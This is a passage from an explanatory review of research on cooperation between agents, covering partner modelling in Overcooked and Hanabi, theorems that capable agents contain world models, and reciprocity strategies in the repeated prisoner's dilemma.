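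Hayler and colleagues gave both players a short instruction to reject any plan that depends on an arbitrary convention, meaning one they could replace with a different but equivalent one. With this instruction, the models consistently removed the wall and earned their 5 points. They could follow it without finding out anything about each other, as long as they noticed that they had no agreement. But in games long enough for partners to establish a convention as they play, the instruction made the models too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option. Hayler and colleagues point out that Off-Belief Learning would have the same weakness, because an agent that treats its partner's past moves as random can't learn a code from them.

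## Must a model of the partner be built in?

Even without a code agreed in advance, a player may learn how a new partner behaves as the game goes on. In the general problem, called ad hoc teamwork, an agent has to work well with teammates it has never met, either immediately or after very little practice. The agent shares its teammates' goal, but its designer has no control over them. The designer can give the agent a component that represents its partner, or train it with many different partners or in many different places and see whether it learns to adjust.

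### Overcooked

Much of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to study cooperation between people and programs. Two cooks move around a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. Both cooks see the whole kitchen and share one reward, so neither has a secret goal or private information about the kitchen. But neither knows how the other will act, for example which pot it will fill.

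Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with copies of themselves and much worse with people. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only the top one while people used both, so the agent often stood waiting by the top pot as the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents' play relied on traffic flowing in one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

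Carroll and colleagues also recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, trained a network to imitate the players, and then trained an agent to play well with that network. Sixty people each played five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation scored significantly higher overall than those trained by self-play or in a population of agents. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. It used both pots, and when carrying onions it tended to adapt to the person's route.

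This agent has no separate component for the person. During training, the program treated the imitation's moves as part of the kitchen's behaviour, like the soup's cooking time. An explicit model of people can therefore help train an agent that has no such model itself.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The imitation moved more erratically than a self-play partner, so the agent may have benefited from encountering more situations, whether or not the imitation resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, but suggested training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens to test whether variety alone would be enough.

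### Explicit models: types, characters and intentions

The traditional explicit approach to ad hoc teamwork starts with a list of partner types, each of which is a policy. The agent updates the probability of each type by Bayes' rule, as the helper in the corridor does for goals, and chooses the action that does best on average. Suppose a partner is equally likely to be a cook, who fetches onions 80% of the time and dishes 20% of the time, or a waiter, who does the reverse. If the partner fetches an onion, another onion and then a dish, the probability that it is a cook rises to 0.8, so the agent should probably take over the serving.

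Knowing a partner's type is different from knowing its goal. The cook and the waiter both want soup delivered and differ only in policy. The agent can use the types without knowing why either partner behaves as it does. However, somebody has to supply the list of types, and a real partner may not fit any of them.

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, replaced the list with an observer that learns how to model the agents it meets. Their program, ToMnet, has three parts:

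- The character network turns recordings of an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers that summarizes what kind of agent it is.
- The mental state network does the same for what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
- The prediction network uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next.

ToMnet is an observer that trains on many agents and learns what to expect of a new one. In one experiment, agents walked around a grid with four objects, and each agent strongly preferred one of them. Some agents also had a large penalty for walking and usually took whatever was nearest. After seeing one episode in which an agent made a long detour to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek the orange object again from anywhere in a new grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object instead, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take the nearest one again.

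Rabinowitz and colleagues also built a version of the false-belief test. An agent had to visit a marked square before collecting its favourite object, and when it stepped on the square, the objects sometimes changed places. An agent that couldn't see the change continued to act as if its object were still in the old place. ToMnet, which received the whole grid as input, learned to predict this mistake, although its designers hadn't built in the idea that agents have beliefs. With further training, it could also report where an agent believed the objects were.

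ToMnet's partner model is explicit because its designers set aside components for the agent's character and mental state, though they left the contents to training. The network learned to distinguish agents that followed walls on their left from those that followed walls on their right, a difference the designers hadn't known about. ToMnet shows that a program can learn to infer goals and false beliefs from behaviour, but because it only observes and predicts, it doesn't show how much a helper would gain from doing so.

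### A human test of inferred intentions

Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, measured that gain with people in a custom version of Overcooked. They compared two planning programs that needed no training with partners. The basic planner scores each available subtask, such as chopping an onion or serving a soup, by its importance minus the walking distance, and usually picks the highest-scoring one. It ignores what its partner is doing, so both may set off for the same onion.

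The other planner infers its partner's current subtask by working out which moves would lead towards each subtask and applying Bayes' rule to the partner's latest move. If both players are pursuing the same subtask and the partner is closer, the planner picks a different one.

The study had 111 participants: 27 played with the basic planner, 28 with the planner that inferred intentions, and 56 with each other in silent pairs. Everyone played five maps for 500 time steps each. Human pairs scored highest. People playing with the planner that inferred intentions scored about 122 points more than those playing with the basic planner (95% confidence interval 70 to 174). A dish is worth at most 150 points and loses a point for every step of delay, so the gain is close to one extra dish.

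In simulations, giving one of two planners this ability added about 27 points, and giving it to the other as well added another 61. The relative benefit was largest on maps where subtasks were far apart, because a wasted trip does the most harm there.

The experiment compares a planner that takes its partner into account with one that ignores it. A planner that stayed away from any subtask its partner was closer to would also avoid many wasted trips, without inferring the partner's intentions. Lim and colleagues note that their own rule comes close to this heuristic, but they didn't test the heuristic by itself. The result therefore shows that taking some account of the partner helps, but not how much of the gain comes from inferring its intentions.

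### Varied partners and varied places

A designer can also let an agent learn to adapt to its partners through training. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) did this in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, using a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that they developed different habits. They saved each agent at three stages: before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end of training. They then trained a new agent to play well with all 96 saved versions. Since these partners no longer learned, the new agent had to adapt to them. It had a general-purpose memory but no component for modelling partners.

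The table shows how much the choice of training partners mattered. The figures are average deliveries per episode, over five kitchens, when the agent worked with partners it had not trained with.

| Test partner | All three stages | Fully trained partners only | Fully trained partners only, with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
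| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

An agent that had trained only with experts performed very poorly with a beginner. Varying the partners' network design helped somewhat, but less than varying their skill.

Strouse and colleagues also compared their agent with one trained using Carroll and colleagues' method, in which the agent practices with an imitation of people. Their agent delivered significantly more soup, both with a separate imitation of people and in a study with 114 human participants, who also preferred it as a partner. Knowledge about people may still help, because the other agent's training partner had learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen, and an agent trained with a better imitation might have done better.

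This kind of training prepares an agent only for the ways its partners varied. All the partners in Fictitious Co-Play had learned to earn the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen that serves both onion and tomato soup, where a person may dislike onions and use only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions to the person's tomatoes anyway, which produced worthless mixed soups. It had trained with partners who were bad at cooking, but presumably with few, if any, who were good at it and wanted something different.

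#### One partner, many environments

Variety can also come from the environment. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) explores the possibility that Carroll and colleagues had left open. It describes an agent that trained only by self-play but in many different environments. The agent cooperated successfully with people and with agents trained by other methods, including in environments it had never seen.

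The likely reason is that a habit such as "always use the top pot" is no use when the next kitchen has no top pot. An agent trained in constantly changing kitchens develops habits that work in most of them, and other partners can apparently work with those habits too. Because the agent trained only with itself, it had little reason to learn to tell one type of partner from another. Good general habits of cooperation may therefore replace some of the knowledge about a partner that an agent would otherwise need.

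### Choosing a specialist

An agent that trains with many partners may learn one compromise strategy that works tolerably with all of them instead of learning to tell them apart. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* by using several specialists and a component that chooses among them.

They first group the training partners by how well they play with each other's teammates. If $J(A,B)$ is the average score when the two pairs $A$ and $B$ swap teammates, and $J(A,A)$ and $J(B,B)$ are the scores with their own, the similarity of the pairs is

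$$s(A,B)=\frac{2\,J(A,B)}{J(A,A)+J(B,B)}.$$

If two pairs each score 200 but only 50 after swapping partners, their similarity is 0.25, so they probably belong in different groups. For each group, Ni and colleagues train a specialist and a network that predicts what partners in that group intend to do next, such as pick up an onion or deliver a dish. Another network learns to predict the intentions of partners from all groups. During play, the program finds the group whose network's predictions best match those of this general network and uses that group's specialist.

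Ni and colleagues tested the method with simulated partners in seven Overcooked kitchens. When the cooks could see the whole kitchen, the method matched or beat its rival, a single agent trained with all the partners, in six of the seven. When they could see only part of it, the method did so in all seven. In the hardest kitchen, its advantage grew as the number of training partners rose from 5 to 75. The method did worse without the component that chooses among the specialists, so that choice matters. But it also uses several networks where its rival uses one, which may explain some of the advantage. Ni and colleagues didn't test the method with people.

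The program did almost as well when its networks predicted the partner's raw moves, such as a step to the left, as when they predicted 44 kinds of intention. It apparently needs a way to recognize how the partner plays, and predicting intentions serves this purpose only slightly better than predicting moves.

Ni and colleagues also use a guessing game to show how a single agent can fail. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and picks one of four letters. Each Alice has her own code for the numbers. Bob sees the letter and either guesses the number or passes. A correct guess earns one point, a wrong guess loses one, and a pass scores zero. Bob then learns the number. As the number of Alices in training grew, a single Bob fell behind one that inferred which kind of Alice he had met and chose a matching specialist.

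But the game doesn't require that inference. If Alice's code is one-to-one, Bob can pass whenever he sees a new letter, write down the number, and guess correctly from then on. He can work out the fourth letter by elimination, so he passes at most three times and scores at least 13 out of 16. The single agent evidently failed to learn this routine, which requires only remembering what happened.

Building in a partner model can also help language models. In *TOM2VEC*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to predict its partner's upcoming reasoning as ten lists of numbers. During play, the model makes this prediction before reasoning itself. Its average score in three Overcooked kitchens rose from 94.7 to 106.7, while telling the model to think about its partner raised the score to 96.4. A model that was told its partner's actual intention and next action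 scored 117.7, so the built-in prediction gave about half the improvement that this information did.

### A partner model that nobody designed

An agent without a partner component might score well by learning to tell its partners apart or by finding one routine that suits them all, and its score alone doesn't show which. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, therefore examined the memory of such an agent. Their helper is a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers from one time step to the next and updates it with each observation. No part of this memory is reserved for the partner. The helper learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for the soups it delivered and, early on, small extra rewards for steps such as putting onions in the pot.

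The partners differed in how long they had to wait between actions when preparing ingredients and when serving soup. In training, these waiting times came from the set 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 time steps, and the helper later met new partners whose times came from the set 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10. The helper's own waiting time was always 2. Unusually, it could also decide at any time step which of the two jobs its partner should do. A partner that waits 0 steps when preparing ingredients and 10 when serving should prepare ingredients, and a partner with the reverse times should serve. The best help therefore depends on the partner's waiting times, which the helper can find out only by watching.

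Across five kitchens, this helper delivered more soup with new partners than either a network without memory or a recurrent network trained with only one partner. It was also better at giving partners the job they were faster at.

#### What the memory contained

The researchers then used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted combination of the numbers in a network's memory, to predict the partner's speed at each job. At the start of an episode, they did no better than probes trained on random numbers, since the helper hadn't yet seen its partner do anything. They became more accurate as the episode went on, which means the memory had gained information about the partner's speed.

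Another version of the helper trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't assign their jobs. Its memory contained much less information about their speeds, less even than that of the helper trained with a single partner. This fits the value of information, because a helper gains little by remembering a fact it can't use. But in this version the partner also did one job for the first half of the episode and the other for the second half, so the helper got no evidence about the second job until halfway through. That may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

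Making the helper itself faster had a similar effect. The helper then tended to settle on a policy that ignored its partner's abilities, presumably because it could do most of the work alone.

#### A change of partner halfway through

A helper could also form an impression of its partner at the start of an episode and stick to it. To check this, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained a helper whose partner changed at a random moment in half of the episodes. They tested it in three kitchens, in episodes of 600 time steps. For the first 300 steps, the partner was fast with ingredients and slow at serving. A partner with the opposite strengths then replaced it unannounced.

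The rate of deliveries fell and then recovered. The helper had its partner spend most of the time on ingredients before the change and on serving afterwards. The numbers in the helper's memory also shifted towards the pattern seen in episodes where the partner was a fast server throughout.

#### Helpers that could not see their partners

In the last experiment, the helper couldn't see its partner. It observed only its own position, the direction it was facing and what it was holding. It no longer assigned jobs, and the partner prepared ingredients. Partners ranged from never moving at random to always doing so. The helper could still detect the partner's effects on its own work, such as whether soup was ready when it came to collect some.

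| Helper without sight | Soups per episode with new partners |
|---|---|
| With memory, trained with varied partners | 9.43 |
| With memory, trained with one partner | 5.8 |
| Without memory | 1.08 |

Memory and varied training clearly help here. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the helper formed a model of its partner's competence solely from how the work went. The scores are weaker evidence for this than the probes are for the sighted helper, because varied training could have taught the helper a routine that works with both good and bad partners, such as checking the pot often.

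#### How far the result goes

The study shows that a helper can learn what it needs to know about a partner without a component designed for the purpose. However, the partners differed only in ability, not in what they wanted or believed, and a false belief may be much harder to detect than slow work. All the experiments took place in Overcooked, in kitchens no larger than five by five squares. In the experiments with sighted helpers, the researchers also kept the best of five training runs for each kitchen, so a typical run may do worse.

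The probes show that the helper's memory contains information about its partner's speed, but not that the helper uses it. When the helper reassigns its new partner, it must be responding to something correlated with the partner's speed. This could be the information the probes found or a stand-in, such as finished soups that nobody has collected. One could test this by changing the relevant numbers in the memory and checking whether the helper then assigns its partner a different job. Mon-Williams and colleagues propose a related future experiment, in which a helper would start an episode with its memory from the end of an earlier one.

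### Do capable agents always contain a model?

In Overcooked, a partner model appeared under some conditions but not others. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, however it was designed or trained.

Their environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can see. Action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe what the agent does when given different goals can then calculate an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$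 with

$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an agent that always does as well as possible on goals with up to 101 subgoals, the estimate of a 0.7 probability is off by at most 0.065. The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose we want to know how often a machine starts when the agent presses its button. We give the agent a choice of two goals. It can turn left first and succeed if the machine starts at most $k$ times in 100 presses, or turn right first and succeed if the machine starts more than $k$ times. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. If the machine starts 70% of the time, the agent turns right when $k$ is 50 and left when $k$ is 90. It switches at about 70, so we can work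 out the probability from its choices alone.

Richens and colleagues also show that an agent concerned only with the next step can behave perfectly even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered the probabilities fairly accurately even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

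The theorem, like the probes, is about information. It proves that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but it does not prove that the agent consults a model or plans with one.

#### When the agent can't see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully see. For agents that act at random, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because with a higher $\delta$ an agent could meet the standard by tossing a coin over every bet.

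Surprisingly, the extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof refer to the true states, whether or not the agent can recognize them, and have no deadline. After its first move, the agent can wander at random and still do as well as possible, so it has to know the true probabilities but never which state it is in. The result might be false if the agent were penalized for taking too long. It does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent can see, because in a world where everything looks alike, the agent can then do perfectly well without knowing the true probabilities.

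#### From environments to partners

Neither paper proves anything about partners, so applying the theorems to them is an inference. It starts from the observation that Carroll and colleagues used in training: to a helper, a partner with a fixed policy is part of the environment. If $a$ is the partner's action, $b$ the helper's, and $T$ gives the effect of both, the helper faces the probabilities

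$$P(s'\mid s,b)=\sum_a \pi_P(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

A helper that can achieve many long goals alongside this partner must then have learned these probabilities, which depend on what the partner does. For example, if the partner picks up onions from the counter 70% of the time, the helper's policy should reflect that. The theorem may therefore support the claim that a sufficiently capable helper contains a model of its partner's behaviour.

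The inference has several gaps. The theorem doesn't cover the helpers in Overcooked, because they pursue a single goal. It also assumes fixed probabilities, but a real partner learns, gets tired and reacts to the helper. One could treat the partner's memory and mood as hidden parts of the state, but the helper would then be in the situation Cifuentes describes, and the same caveats would apply.

Ad hoc teamwork fits the theorem even less well. If the partner's type is part of the state and stays fixed for the whole episode, no action can lead from a state with a slow partner to one with a fast partner. This breaks the assumption that every state can be reached from every other. The theorem also doesn't apply if each new partner is treated as a new environment, because it concerns new goals in one environment. Richens and colleagues mention an earlier, possibly more relevant result that agents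 that can adapt to many changes in their environment must have learned what causes what.

Even where the inference holds, it applies only to the partner's behaviour. A partner who carries a dish to the pot may want to serve the soup, may wrongly believe that it is ready, or may do this every few minutes out of habit. If all three act the same way in every state of this kitchen, their action probabilities are identical, and a helper can know those probabilities exactly without knowing which partner it has. The difference would show only if something changed, for instance if someone put a sign on the pot saying that the soup needed another ten minutes.

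## Does cooperation between self-interested agents require reading motives?

In Hanabi and Overcooked, both players get the same reward, so helping never leaves the helper worse off. In a mixed-motive game, helping can lower the helper's own reward, and the partner may give nothing in return. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Alice and Bob each decide whether to give or keep, and giving takes 1 point from the giver and adds 3 to the other player's score.

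| Alice's points, Bob's points | Bob gives | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Alice keeps | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Alice and Bob each get 1 more point by keeping than by giving, whatever the other does. If they are self-interested and meet only once, both keep and get nothing, although they could have had 2 points each by both giving. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the general definition of this game. Each player can cooperate (here, give) or defect (here, keep), and the payoffs satisfy $T>R>P>S$, where $T$ is for defecting against a cooperator, $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for cooperating with a defector.

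Repeating the game can change Alice's best move. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability $\delta$, and Bob plays tit-for-tat, giving in the first round and then copying Alice's last move. If Alice gives, she loses 1 point now and gains 3 in the next round, if there is one. She should therefore give whenever $3\delta>1$, that is, when the chance of another round is above one third. If Bob always gave or always kept, she should keep. Her best move depends on whether Bob's behaviour responds to hers, regardless of his motives.

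Tit-for-tat needs even less information, because it depends only on the partner's last move and not on the motive behind it. However, it handles mistakes badly. If the players take turns and Bob accidentally keeps instead of giving, Alice copies him, he copies her, and neither gives again until one of them makes another mistake. To deal with this, researchers have devised other fixed rules that specify the probability of giving after each outcome of the last round.

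| Rule | Both gave | I gave, you kept | I kept, you gave | Both kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift both forgive defections, but neither can distinguish an accident from greed. Generous tit-for-tat forgives both equally often, and win-stay, lose-shift cooperates half the time with an opponent who always defects.

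### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that tries to make this distinction. Their Bayesian Reciprocator has a social preference, meaning a term in its objective that depends on how well others do. Agent $i$ chooses the action that maximizes

$$U_i=R_i+\sum_{j\neq i}B_{ij}\,R_j,$$

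where $R_i$ is its own payoff, $R_j$ is the payoff of another player, and $B_{ij}$ is the probability it assigns to $j$ having the same kind of utility function as itself. It values the payoffs of others to the extent that it believes they would do the same for it. In the game above, giving is worth $-1+3B_{ij}$, so the Reciprocator gives when $B_{ij}$ is above one third. It considers only the current game and does not plan for later rounds.

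The Reciprocator learns about others by Bayes' rule, like the helper in the corridor. But here the likelihood of an action under each utility function also depends on what the other player believes about the Reciprocator.

Suppose Bob is a Reciprocator and Alice could be a Reciprocator, an altruist who values his payoff as much as her own, or a selfish player who ignores it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assign a prior probability of one half to the agent's own type and divide the rest equally among the other types. If players do the opposite of what they intend 10% of the time, Bob's beliefs change as follows.

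| What Bob has seen | Reciprocator | Altruist | Selfish | Bob's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 25% | 25% | Give |
| Alice gives | 64% | 32% | 4% | Give |
| Alice keeps | 17% | 8% | 75% | Keep |
| Bob kept, then Alice keeps | 64% | 4% | 32% | Give |
| Bob kept, then Alice gives | 17% | 75% | 8% | Keep |

Alice's "keep" is evidence against her being a Reciprocator in the third row, but evidence for it in the fourth, where Bob has just kept and a Reciprocator in her place would think him selfish and keep too. In the last row, Alice's generosity makes her look like an altruist, and Bob takes advantage of it because he values only agents of his own type.

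This lets two Reciprocators recover from a mistake that would trap players using tit-for-tat. Bob keeps by accident, and Alice keeps in return. Bob understands why she kept, so he gives. By the same rule, his gift raises Alice's belief that he is a Reciprocator from 17% back to 50%, so she gives too. A mistake does even less damage later in a relationship. If Bob is 90% sure Alice is a Reciprocator and thinks there is only a 1% chance she is selfish, one "keep" lowers the 90% to 83%.

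To interpret Alice's retaliation, Bob has to know what she believes about him, which could depend on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by using a shared belief based only on what both players have seen, much as the Bayesian Action Decoder does in Hanabi.

All the payoffs are public in this model. Bob knows that if Alice had given, she would have lost 1 point and he would have gained 3. Only the value she places on his payoff is hidden. If he didn't know how much she would lose by giving, she might have chosen "keep" only because the loss was too large. Estimating hidden rewards is harder, and the Reciprocator does not attempt it.

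#### A different game every time

The fixed rules apply only to games with two actions, one of which counts as cooperating. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wanted an agent that could handle unfamiliar games, so they wrote a program that generates new ones. It picks a player to decide and draws the options at random. For example, the player might choose between losing 1 so that one person gains 3, losing 2 so that another person gains 7, and doing nothing. The options have no labels, so an agent must judge them by their payoffs.

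The researchers then simulated evolution in populations of ten Reciprocators, altruists and selfish players. In each generation, one player switched to the type of another, usually a successful one, or occasionally to a random type. When 2.5% of actions were errors, selfish players did best if each pair played only one or two games, and Reciprocators became the most common type if each pair played three or more. With nine games per pair, Reciprocators beat selfish players when the error rate was below 30%.

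Reciprocators also succeeded when no two players met more than once, as long as enough encounters were public, because they could learn about a stranger by watching how that stranger treated others. Under these conditions, cooperation survived error rates above 20%. Errors of perception did much more damage, and selfish players took over once these reached 7.5%. When two observers see different things, each still assumes that the other saw the same thing, so they wrongly treat their beliefs as shared.

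#### Against the fixed rules

In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator competed with the four fixed rules above and several others. Cooperation among the fixed rules broke down when more than 10% of actions were errors, but the Reciprocator still did best at two to three times that rate. It also sustained cooperation in shorter games and when giving brought smaller benefits.

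This is good evidence that the agent as a whole works, but weaker evidence that it needs to infer motives. The fixed rules remember one round, whereas the Reciprocator uses everything it has seen. It also starts with a list of the types it might meet in the tournament, which a real agent would rarely have. A rule with a longer memory but no idea of motives might close some of the gap. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) compares 164 strategies and reports that those with long memories did better than many that excel in two-player contests. Some strategies that the researchers evolved also developed "handshakes", opening sequences of moves that let them recognize their own kind, and so identify a fellow cooperator, without inferring what the other player values.

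Inferring intentions can also make noise more harmful. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) describes a spiral between two agents that both infer intentions. An accident persuades one agent that the other is hostile, so it retaliates. The other correctly recognizes the retaliation as hostile and retaliates too. The spiral dies down with a tit-for-tat partner, because tit-for-tat has no beliefs that the accident could change. The Bayesian Reciprocator has some protection against the spiral, since it considers what its partner believed when the partner retaliated.

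### Recognizing the opponent without reading its motives

Evolution can also produce cooperation between individuals who know nothing of each other's motives. In *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Morozov and Feigel (2026) require only that individuals recognize their opponents consistently and are more willing to cooperate with some than with others. In the older models, each individual is equally likely to cooperate with everyone it meets.

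Morozov gives example payoffs in Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026). They have the same form as Alice and Bob's, except that a cooperator loses 10 points and the opponent gains 20. If everyone in a population cooperates, each earns 10 points per meeting. In the older models, cooperators cannot treat a defecting mutant differently, so it earns 20 points per meeting and spreads. Morozov says such a population collapses into defection within about 500 generations.

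If the others can recognize the mutant, its success depends on how they happen to respond to it. It earns nothing and dies out if they defect, but spreads if they cooperate. As it spreads, its descendants soon meet mostly each other, and unless they cooperate among themselves, the population collapses. Morozov describes a cycle in which one group dominates until a new mutant starts to outcompete it and a chaotic transition follows.

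Individuals in this model don't have to work out whether an opponent means well. Morozov sometimes says that they "like" each other, but he means only a probability of cooperating. Natural selection preserves the patterns of response that benefit the individuals using them. Recognizing an opponent can be very simple. Rutgers, Morozov's university, suggests that microbes might tell each other apart by chemical signals. But cooperation is not certain. A chart in AlphaGalileo's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought* shows two simulated populations over 2,000 generations, and one collapses into selfishness.

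Morozov and Feigel show that recognition can be enough for cooperation to evolve. This is compatible with the findings of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, whose Reciprocator infers motives and can outcompete certain simpler agents. Morozov and Feigel's individuals always play the same game, and their responses to each type of opponent can develop over hundreds of generations, whereas the Reciprocator has to judge a stranger within a few moves, in games that neither has played before. An inherited response to a familiar opponent would be little use in a new game, because it doesn't specify which of the new options counts as cooperating.

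The two strategies are also likely to differ in how well they resist disguise. An impostor that looks like a cooperator should do well against individuals that go by appearance, though Morozov leaves such deception to future research. A Reciprocator could also use appearance, but only to set its initial belief, which a few defections would correct. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did not include strategies that recognize opponents by appearance in their tournaments, so it is unclear how much better the Reciprocator would do than those strategies in a stable population.

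### Learning to cooperate without being told who is there

Two agents that learn by trial and error usually end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because each learns while the other is still changing and defecting scores higher at every step. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that such agents can learn to cooperate if they have to work out whom they are playing.

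In their version, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 2, and a game lasts 100 rounds. Each learning agent is a recurrent network, like the helpers that Mon-Williams and colleagues studied in Overcooked. It plays half of its training games against another learning agent and half against a simple opponent with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody tells the agent which kind of opponent it has.

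With this training, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Two changes, tested separately, each led to mutual defection instead. In one, the researchers told the agents at the start of each game whether they were playing another learner or a simple opponent and, if it was a simple one, what its five probabilities were. In the other, they removed the simple opponents from training.

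To explain this, Weis and colleagues trained agents in separate stages.

1. **Adaptation.** An agent trained only with the simple opponents learned to infer an opponent's policy during the game and switch to the best reply. An agent like this cooperates with an opponent that resembles tit-for-tat and mostly defects against one that doesn't.
2. **Extortion.** The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to play so that the first did best by cooperating, while it defected often enough to take the larger share itself. This works only on an opponent that adapts, since there is no point in putting pressure on one that always plays the same way.
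3. **Mutual extortion.** Two of these extortionists then trained against each other. Each one's pressure made the other cooperate more during a game, and training reinforced the change until both were cooperating.

In mixed training, the simple opponents force the agents to remain adaptable, which also leaves them open to pressure from other learners. If an agent knows from the start that its opponent is another learner, it can reserve its adaptability for the simple opponents. The other learner then presumably cannot pressure it, and ordinary training leads both to defect.

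These agents need information about their co-players' policies rather than their motives. Each simple opponent is defined by five random numbers and has no motives to infer. The learners are self-interested, and neither gives any weight to the other's reward. The route to cooperation is also somewhat fragile. With one of the two learning algorithms, pairs of extortionists moved towards cooperation but then, in some training runs, fell back into defection.

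### Predicting a partner and caring about it

The Bayesian Reciprocator predicts what its partner will do and also values its partner's payoff. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated these two abilities. Active inference is a theory in which agents act to minimize a quantity called expected free energy. Here that mostly amounts to maximizing

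$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{own expected payoff}+\lambda\times\text{partner's expected payoff},$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Agents that learn about their partner also get a bonus for actions that would reveal how much it cares.

The payoffs are $T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$ and $S=0$. Suppose the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability $p$. Cooperating instead of defecting then changes its own expected payoff by $-(1+p)$ and its partner's by $4-p$. The weighted sum is

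$$(1-\lambda)\big(-(1+p)\big)+\lambda(4-p)=5\lambda-1-p,$$

so an agent that looks only at the current round should cooperate when $\lambda$ is above $(1+p)/5$. This threshold lies between 0.2 and 0.4, depending on $p$. If $\lambda=0$, the sum is negative for every $p$, and no prediction about the partner can make cooperation worthwhile.

The simulation results are consistent with this. Two agents that learned to predict each other but had $\lambda=0$ never both cooperated in the same round. Two agents with the same ability to predict and $\lambda=0.6$ both cooperated in 95% of rounds. Better prediction made some difference near the threshold, where learning about a caring partner raised mutual cooperation from 47% to 53% for an agent with $\lambda=0.4$.

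When a caring agent met a selfish one, it cooperated almost every time while the selfish agent defected. On average, the caring agent earned 4.99 points less per round than its partner, nearly the largest difference possible. It could learn that its partner was selfish, but it kept valuing the partner's payoff because the weight it gave that payoff, $\lambda$, was fixed. The Bayesian Reciprocator avoids this by giving less weight to another agent's payoff as evidence of that agent's selfishness grows. Reading motives can therefore protect an agent that cares about others, although tit-for-tat also limits its losses to a selfish partner just by copying what that partner did.

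#### Looking further ahead

The result for $\lambda=0$ depends on planning only one round ahead. Alice could cooperate with a tit-for-tat player out of pure self-interest because she looked one round further. Albarracin and colleagues also tested longer planning. An agent with $\lambda=0.3$ cooperated with tit-for-tat 47% of the time when it considered only the current round and 95% when it considered two, and its average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93. Planning ahead made little difference against partners that hardly responded to the agent's moves.

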